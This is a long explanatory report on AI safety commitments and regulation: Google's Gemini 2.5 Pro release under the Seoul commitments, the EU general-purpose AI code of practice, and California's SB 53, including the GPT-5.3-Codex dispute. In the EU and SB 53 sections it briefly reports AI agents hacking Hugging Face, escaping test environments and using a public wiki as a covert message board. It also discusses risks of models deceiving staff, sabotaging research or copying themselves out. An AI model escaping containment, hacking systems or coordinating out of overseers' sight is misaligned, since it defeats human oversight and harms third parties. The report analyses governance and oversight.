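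## The Seoul commitments and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025 a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety commitments it had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping them. The two sides agreed on most of the facts about the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and disagreed mainly about what Google had promised.

### The promises made in Seoul

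The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the publication date on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Some press reports wrongly put the summit in February. The first 16 signers included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. Three of their promises matter here:

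- **Testing:** to assess a model's risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". Companies should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers or their home governments.
- **Public transparency:** to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
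- **Outside involvement:** to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

The text does not define "deploying", and it sets no deadline for publishing test results.

People already had reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By April 2024, three of them had not yet given that access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests AI models for the British government. Computer Weekly asked the department responsible for the institute whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for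 themselves".

### A model without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It advertised the model as the leader on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the spokesperson did not address the reporters' questions about whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model.

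Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model was an "experimental" release. Doshi said that Google makes such releases in a limited way to collect feedback, and that it would publish a model card at the production launch. But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

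Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. The first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model with an older one on five automated measures, such as how often it broke content rules. Google said it had tested for dangerous capabilities before release, but gave no results from those tests. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused some harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

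Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston suggested Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until every user had the model. Google said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

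On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that did include results and described its main tests of the March model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations. Google released a newer version of the model about a week later, so anyone who wanted to read the results before using the March model had only that week to do so while it was still the latest.

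### What Google had tested, and when

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its 9 May edition, reports that the model did not reach any of the levels at which Google would consider a capability seriously dangerous. The model did set off an early warning for hacking, so Google planned to test more often and speed up work on its safeguards.

Google sets these early warnings well below the danger levels. If a model does not trigger one, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will also stay below the danger level, so it relies partly on tests of older models. Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous, and it used its tests of the March version in the same way to judge the May version. Because the March version had triggered the hacking warning, Google repeated some of those tests.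 The March version had solved 21 of the 48 challenges in one set and the May version solved 22, which supports the assumption for those two versions.

Still, Google has not made clear whether it finished testing the March model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. In the April edition of the model's card, it listed these tests among activities "prior to release". In the May edition, it dropped those words and described the tests in a separate section. Google may have made the change only because the card now covered two versions, but outsiders cannot rule out Bankston's first explanation.

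Google disclosed even less about testing by outsiders, and did so in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google had disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 15 | Nothing, although Fortune had asked about government testing |
| 16 April | 22 | Nothing in the first model card |
| 28 April | 34 | It had used outside testers, whom it did not name |
| June | About 90 | Paid civil society and commercial groups had tested the May version; it still named none of them |
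| 29 August | 157 | AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model, AISI only after its release |

The June disclosure appeared in a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google wrote that the outside groups had chosen their own methods and could switch off the safety filters. One group found that the model's answers on chemical and biological weapons were too general to help an attacker. But Google's own experts rated how serious the findings were, and the groups did not test the final version. Google had promised to publish the report after the model's general release, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* dates to 17 June, so the report was roughly on time by Google's own timetable.

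### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, spent the summer pressing Google over the episode. Its supporters held a mock trial outside the company's London offices, as Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, reported in July. On 29 August its British branch published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked Google to:

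1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
2. publish a timetable for future safety reports
3. name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so

Press reports gave the number of signatories as 60, and the list has since grown to 63. Only 14 are members of the House of Commons, while 22 sit in the House of Lords and 27 belong to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI gathered support by having volunteers email their representatives, and many signatories probably relied on its account of the facts. The list is therefore evidence of cross-party political support for the complaint rather than of 63 separate investigations.

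The letter mentioned a "minimal" model card but left out the fuller card of 28 April and the June technical report, which had several pages on outside testing. PauseAI did mention both in its background note, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, where it pointed out that Google had still not named the testers.

The letter also singled out Google. But OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A reader who saw only the letter could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Google was worse than its competitors.

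Google's reply was accurate but misleading. "We're fulfilling our public commitments," a spokesperson told TIME, adding that Google's models undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that AISI had tested the model before its release, which was the point that mattered most to the critics. TIME learned only by following up that Google had shared the model with AISI after the release.

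### How both sides could cite the same text

Much of the dispute depends on when Google "deployed" the model. The letter's signatories thought it had done so on 25 March, when anyone could use it. Doshi's explanation implies a later date, because Google reserved its model card for the production launch. If deployment meant the general release in June, Google published even the fuller card seven weeks before deployment.

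The signatories have the better argument. The commitments apply to models according to what they can do, and the word "experimental" does not appear in them. Google itself treated the label as flexible, explaining in a footnote to the May card that the model it had called a "preview" in April was the "experimental" version from March under another name. The label also makes little difference to the risks posed by a model that hundreds of millions of people can use.

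But even if Google deployed the model in March, it did not necessarily break the promise about testing. The companies had promised to assess risks before deployment, not to publish the results by then, and Google says it did assess them. PauseAI partly accepts this, since its background note accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of that promise.

The phrase "as appropriate" gave Google more discretion over outside testing. The letter described a commitment to test models before deployment with input from independent evaluators as appropriate. The original text covers testing before deployment and outside evaluations in separate sentences, and the one on outside evaluations doesn't say when companies must consider them. A company can therefore decide that testing by AISI is appropriate after release, or not at all. The commitments also define a company's home government by the location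 of its headquarters. Google's is in the United States, although its AI division is in London, so the text did not specifically promise AISI anything. Google's critics could reply that a test after release comes too late to prevent the release. That is a good argument for a stronger commitment, but the signers did not agree to one in Seoul.

PauseAI's strongest case concerns the promise to explain how outsiders take part. The words "if at all" would have let Google answer that no government had tested the model, but Google still had to answer, and Fortune had asked directly. Google could have cited the exception for commercial secrets, but it is hard to see what secret it would have revealed by confirming AISI's involvement, which it did in August anyway. Google would have to argue that the promise had no deadline. On that reading a company could wait until a model was obsolete, so the fairest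 description is that Google kept this promise about five months late, and only under pressure.

### The minister's answer

The British government had a chance to settle the matter before the letter appeared. On 2 July an MP asked what assessment the science secretary had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, replied five days later. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with all the major developers. Clark also welcomed Google's "recently published framework" on emerging risks such as deception by AI models, and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

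Clark reached no conclusion on whether Google had kept its commitments. The praise did not address the complaint, because a company can publish a good framework and still release a model without a safety report. The latest framework at the time was probably the one dated 4 February 2025 in Google DeepMind's list of versions, seven weeks before the March release.

AISI is part of Clark's department, so the department could find out whether AISI had received the model before release. Fortune had asked about this in April, but the public did not learn the answer until TIME reported it in August. The government may have had a reasonable motive for staying silent. AISI depended on companies to share their models voluntarily, and a company that expected public criticism might share less. But this dependence also makes the government a poor judge of whether companies keep their word.

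The Seoul commitments name no body to decide whether a company has complied, and nobody else had the authority to decide whether Google had. The American government could have asked Google for more detail, but the Trump administration had signalled a lighter approach to regulation. Journalists could establish dates and ask questions, and Nolan and Kahn cautiously wrote of an "apparent violation". PauseAI read the text closely but was campaigning for a particular result. The problem extends beyond Seoul, since *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many of the companies' own safety policies too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had followed them. Google scored highly in an audit of its White House commitments, but that audit ended before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

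### Google's later releases

Google was more careful with its next big releases. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering, but said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time" for safety evaluations and expert advice. The criticism in April might have prompted this decision, but the parliamentarians' letter cannot have, because it came more than three months later.

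Google published a model card and safety results when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, according to an assessment on thezvi, the newsletter of AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. That month it also issued a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). These publications met the most basic demand of Google's critics, although the assessment criticized Google for again failing to name its outside testers. In a post on 11 December about a closer partnership with AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. Google had taken five months to name the same three for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

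## Signing the European Union's code of practice

The European Commission published the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The code has a regulator behind it, whereas the Seoul commitments named nobody to decide whether a company had kept them. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet legal duties, and the Commission has said in writing that it will treat companies that sign differently from those that don't. A signature is therefore part of a regulator's procedure as well as something for reporters to interpret.

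### The code and the law

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has put legal duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. The code is one way of showing that a company meets those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final version, which has three chapters:

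- **Transparency:** companies document each model on a standard form.
- **Copyright:** companies adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- **Safety and security:** companies manage the "systemic risks" of the most advanced models. These are risks of large-scale harm, for instance from biological weapons, hacking or a loss of control over the AI.

The code's first two chapters apply to all makers of general-purpose models, while the third applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The third chapter covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

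Part of the code's third chapter covers what a headcount leaves out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The White House commitments of 2023 had only asked companies to "empower" their safety teams. But "appropriate" is still a matter of judgement. The Commission published its explanation 15 months after the code, partly to tell companies what the four responsibilities meant.

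The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code creates no legal duties of its own. Companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, and signatories can withdraw at any time.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, with no explanation for the lower number. Most of the 21 probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so their signatures provide little information about safety.

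Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and the reasons it gave did not concern how it tests its own models. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies.

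xAI took a middle course. On 31 July it said that it would sign the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, but it did not sign the other two. It called some requirements elsewhere in the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental" to innovation and objected that the copyright rules were too broad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. The Commission says that xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

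Apple, Nvidia and China's DeepSeek also develop AI models and are missing from the list. Their absence is harder to interpret than Meta's, because Meta gave its reasons.

### How reporters described the choice

Much of the coverage sorted companies by whether they had signed. Kroet's (2025) headline, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, made the refusal sound like a snub to the regulator. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* contrasted Meta with OpenAI, which had said it would sign. Google and Anthropic had not yet stated their positions, so the article compared Meta with only one competitor.

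LatestLY came closest to treating a signature as a verdict on safety, writing that xAI had "affirmed its commitment to AI safety" with its announcement. Earlier that month xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, and in May it had missed its own deadline for a safety framework, so the signature would have falsely reassured a reader who relied on it. Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU's AI Code of Practice* was more careful and mentioned "a catch" in its headline, but this referred to the two chapters xAI had not signed rather than its safety record.

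The coverage was fairer to Meta than the word "rebuffs" suggests. Bloomberg Law put the company's objection in its headline, and Kroet and The Decoder both quoted Kaplan. None of them said that Meta was careless about safety, but a reader could easily infer it from a story about one company refusing rules that another had accepted. In a report on the first signatories, Kroet usefully cautioned that they still had to comply with the Act.

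### What a signature is worth to the Commission

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how the office will treat the two groups:

| | Companies that sign | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | They can rely on the code. | They must report their own measures and explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code's. |
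| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the code. | They may get more requests for information and for access to their models. |
| Early shortfalls | The AI Office assumes good faith if they need time to carry out every measure. | The FAQ offers no similar allowance. |

On its page about the code, the Commission promises companies that signing will "reduce their administrative burden and give them more legal certainty and trust". Signatories were also expected to face smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

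The Commission has a sensible reason to ask more questions of companies that refuse to sign. If a company follows the code, the AI Office knows which measures to look for, but a company with its own methods has to explain them first. The extra questions fill this gap in the office's knowledge and do not necessarily mean that those companies are less safe.

But the FAQ also says that signatories enjoy "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders" because they are open about their measures. Reporters have less reason for that trust because, unlike the Commission, they can't demand the documents behind a signatory's claims.

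Companies could also benefit from signing well before anyone could enforce the rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office could talk to companies but not compel them until August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes the office as spending that first year on support and "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The Lawfare article suggested that the first months of enforcement would help decide whether companies treated the code as a serious framework or "a voluntary gesture".

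### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, take a model off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. This makes a formal answer to the AI Office better evidence than a press statement, which a company can word more loosely.

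The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed duties for "high risk" uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed in force. Models already on the market when those rules began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked:

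- how they protect their models from theft
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety advice
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright.

The Commission did not send the safety questions to some developers, because it had already been in close dialogue with them. It sent the copyright requests to companies that had not published a required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen did not say that the Commission had chosen recipients by whether they had signed the code. Signatories may well have been more likely to be in dialogue with the Commission, since the AI Office chairs their joint task force. But Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot compare how many had signed with how many had refused.

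Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in these dealings, concluded from the requests that the AI Office expects a company to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If so, the AI Office will measure Meta against the code even if Meta refuses to sign it.

### Two signatories under investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, were the first companies publicly known to face questions about safety incidents under the Act. The questions concerned the hacking incidents that also led to the White House accord, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July 2026.

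Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

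On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

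The cases could fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. A decision not to fine the companies would therefore not show that their safety work was sound.

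Another incident shows how a regulator could check a specific promise. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the safety chapter that OpenAI signed also covers incident reporting. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. Only the Commission can compare the date they learned of it with the date the report arrived.

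### Whether the signature predicted anything

Signing the code has not protected companies from scrutiny, at least after a serious incident. It may have affected the order of events, because OpenAI and Anthropic had informal talks and a chance to volunteer documents before they faced formal demands. The Commission might have treated Meta the same way. Meta had also disclosed an incident by September, but it is unclear from these accounts whether the Commission questioned the company about it.

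The investigations are also poor evidence that signatories behave worse than other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, which are better at escaping from a test, and both companies published what had happened. A company that had weaker models or disclosed less could have avoided the Commission's attention without being any safer.

Meta and xAI make a more useful comparison, because xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta did not, yet several other signs favor Meta. Meta gave METR access to its internal models in the early 2026 pilot. xAI did not take part, though METR may not have asked it. Before the code existed, Meta scored 67% in the audit of the White House commitments, the same as Amazon and higher than IBM and Cohere. Those three companies later signed the code in full. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so it has no score. The audit measured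 disclosure, and the METR pilot was a single exercise, so neither proves that Meta is the safer company. But they make it hard to defend ranking xAI above Meta because of its signature.

Companies that signed the full code have also differed from one another. By May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model and Anthropic had not, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. But by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from both companies.

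### Is signing cheap?

A signature is a credible signal of care only if careless companies would lose by signing, and the AI Act makes that unlikely. A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover faces a fine of up to €300 million for breaking the Act, whether or not it has signed the code. Signing changes only how the company shows that it complies. The Commission deliberately made the code easier to use than the alternatives, and less paperwork can appeal to careless companies as much as to careful ones.

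Nearly all the best-known developers signed, which also limits what a signature can show. Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, only Meta did not sign the safety chapter, so a reporter cannot use the signature to rank the other four. According to Bertuzzi, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If the companies were pressured, their signatures are even weaker evidence of what they would have done by choice.

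Signing still has some value as evidence, because the code is more specific than the White House or Seoul commitments and an official body can check it. A signatory has agreed to name who is responsible for risk and to give those people resources. If it doesn't, the AI Office can ask for the records and fine the company for a misleading answer. The threat of a fine could make breaking a promise expensive, but only if the office has the staff and skill to recognise when a company has done so. In an open letter described by Uuk, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warn that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission does not yet appear to have ruled publicly on whether any signatory has followed the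 code.

Refusing to sign is just as hard to interpret. Kaplan's main objection was legal, and a company could meet every duty in the Act while rejecting a code that it thought went further. Paul, Weiss quote the code as helping companies meet their duties "without creating new ones", which counts against his objection. But the drafters' intention doesn't settle whether each of the 40 measures stays within the Act. A company may also sign without liking the rules. Mistral signed the code in full, and it was among the European companies that asked the EU to delay the AI Act for two years.

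Meta's refusal to sign the code could eventually produce better evidence than a signature would have. If Meta has to justify its own measures to the AI Office by comparing them with the code's, the comparison would show which of the code's measures it rejected. If Meta or the Commission published that comparison, reporters could see whether Meta had objected to the code's paperwork or to its safety measures.

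## California's law on published safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still decides most of what to promise, which gives it more discretion than the European code, which specifies what signatories' frameworks should cover.

Outsiders who use a framework as a sign of safety could be asking any of three things:

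1. Has the company published one?
2. Does the company follow it?
3. Would following it make a disaster less likely?

A legislator can quickly check whether a company has a safety framework. Checking whether the company follows it is harder, because that requires comparing the text with the company's conduct, and specialists disagree about which safeguards would work. A British minister answered a question about Gemini 2.5 Pro by welcoming Google's new framework, which addressed only whether the document existed.

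### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

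A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

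- existing standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous
- safeguards for models that cross them
- reviews before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- assessment by outsiders
- updates to the framework
- security of model weights
- response to serious incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

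Other duties give outsiders something to compare with the framework:

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. | All frontier developers | By the model's release |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
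| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million.

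SB 53 would have narrowed the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro but might not have ended it. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, whatever it calls the release, and its safety report is due by then. But the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google had described its "experimental" release as a way to collect feedback, so it could have tried to use that exception, but it would have had to justify giving hundreds of millions of users access for an evaluation.

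### What the law leaves to the companies

SB 53 therefore requires a company to have a framework and follow it, but does little to test whether the framework would reduce risk. The company must discuss all ten subjects, but the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or require any specific safeguard. For example, a company could cover outside assessment by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit.

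In the findings that open the law, legislators wrote that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent and sufficient, and that safety would depend on developers "taking due care" as well as on publication. However, they did not make due care a legal duty. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits and, for some systems, a "kill switch", but the final version contained neither, according to the law firm Steptoe.

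This restraint has a respectable argument behind it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, that legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

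ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by an advocacy group, makes the opposing case. ARI wanted any federal law to require companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and to let agencies set binding standards. Under SB 53, a company can change a promise it finds inconvenient and has 30 days to publish the new version, so it could in principle weaken a rule, release a model and tell the public afterwards.

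New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement in December 2025 described some stricter terms. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, so it has not yet been enforced.

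### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, its first use of that rating in the field. The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework OpenAI has used for several years. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model.

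Within five days, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that promise and therefore violating SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

To guard against customers using the model for hacking, OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests, set up automated monitoring and asked some users to prove their identity. The dispute was about the danger that the model itself might deceive OpenAI's staff, sabotage their research or copy itself out of the company while they were using it. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against this for every model rated "High" in cybersecurity.

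OpenAI replied that the group had misread it. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require these safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The two readings are:

- **The Midas Project:** high hacking ability → safeguards required
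- **OpenAI:** high hacking ability *and* long-range autonomy → safeguards required

They lead to different conclusions only for a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model. A company spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed this.

OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It had no definitive proof that the model was highly capable at hacking, but assumed it was because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, however, it accepted the absence of evidence from imperfect tests as enough to go without the safeguards.

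The same document reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't prove long-range autonomy, since an expert was running the tests, but it makes OpenAI's confidence less convincing. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but conceded that this monitoring reviewed behaviour only after the fact and would not be adequate if its framework did require safeguards for internal use.

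Several specialists rejected OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI also weakens its own position by acknowledging in its note that a reader could take the text to require the safeguards. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the promise is worth little when keeping it might delay the release.

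SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable. The text has no matching excuse for failing to follow a framework, so good faith may not be a defense in that case. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant, and no court has done so. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

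Fortune's handling of the story shows how difficult such a claim is for a reporter. The magazine changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the article. Still, the public could follow the argument within a week because both the promise and the account of the model's safeguards were published. Raising comparable doubts about OpenAI's computing pledge took ten months and half a dozen anonymous sources.

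### Two frameworks at once

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different safeguards at each tier.

In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had released three models since then without assigning any tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its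 practices fit particular regulations.

This allegation is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see that a rating is missing without interpreting a clause. But it is weaker evidence of danger. OpenAI had assessed the models' hacking ability under its older framework and given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating, "critical". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The missing tiers for hacking could therefore be a paperwork failure. Loss of control is more worrying, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for it, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

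Anthropic had also separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. It kept its more detailed scaling policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the legal document defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. If so, Anthropic could hardly violate it. The attorney general could perhaps argue that such a framework fails to describe how the company applies safeguards, which is one of the ten subjects the law requires it to cover, but nobody has tested that argument.

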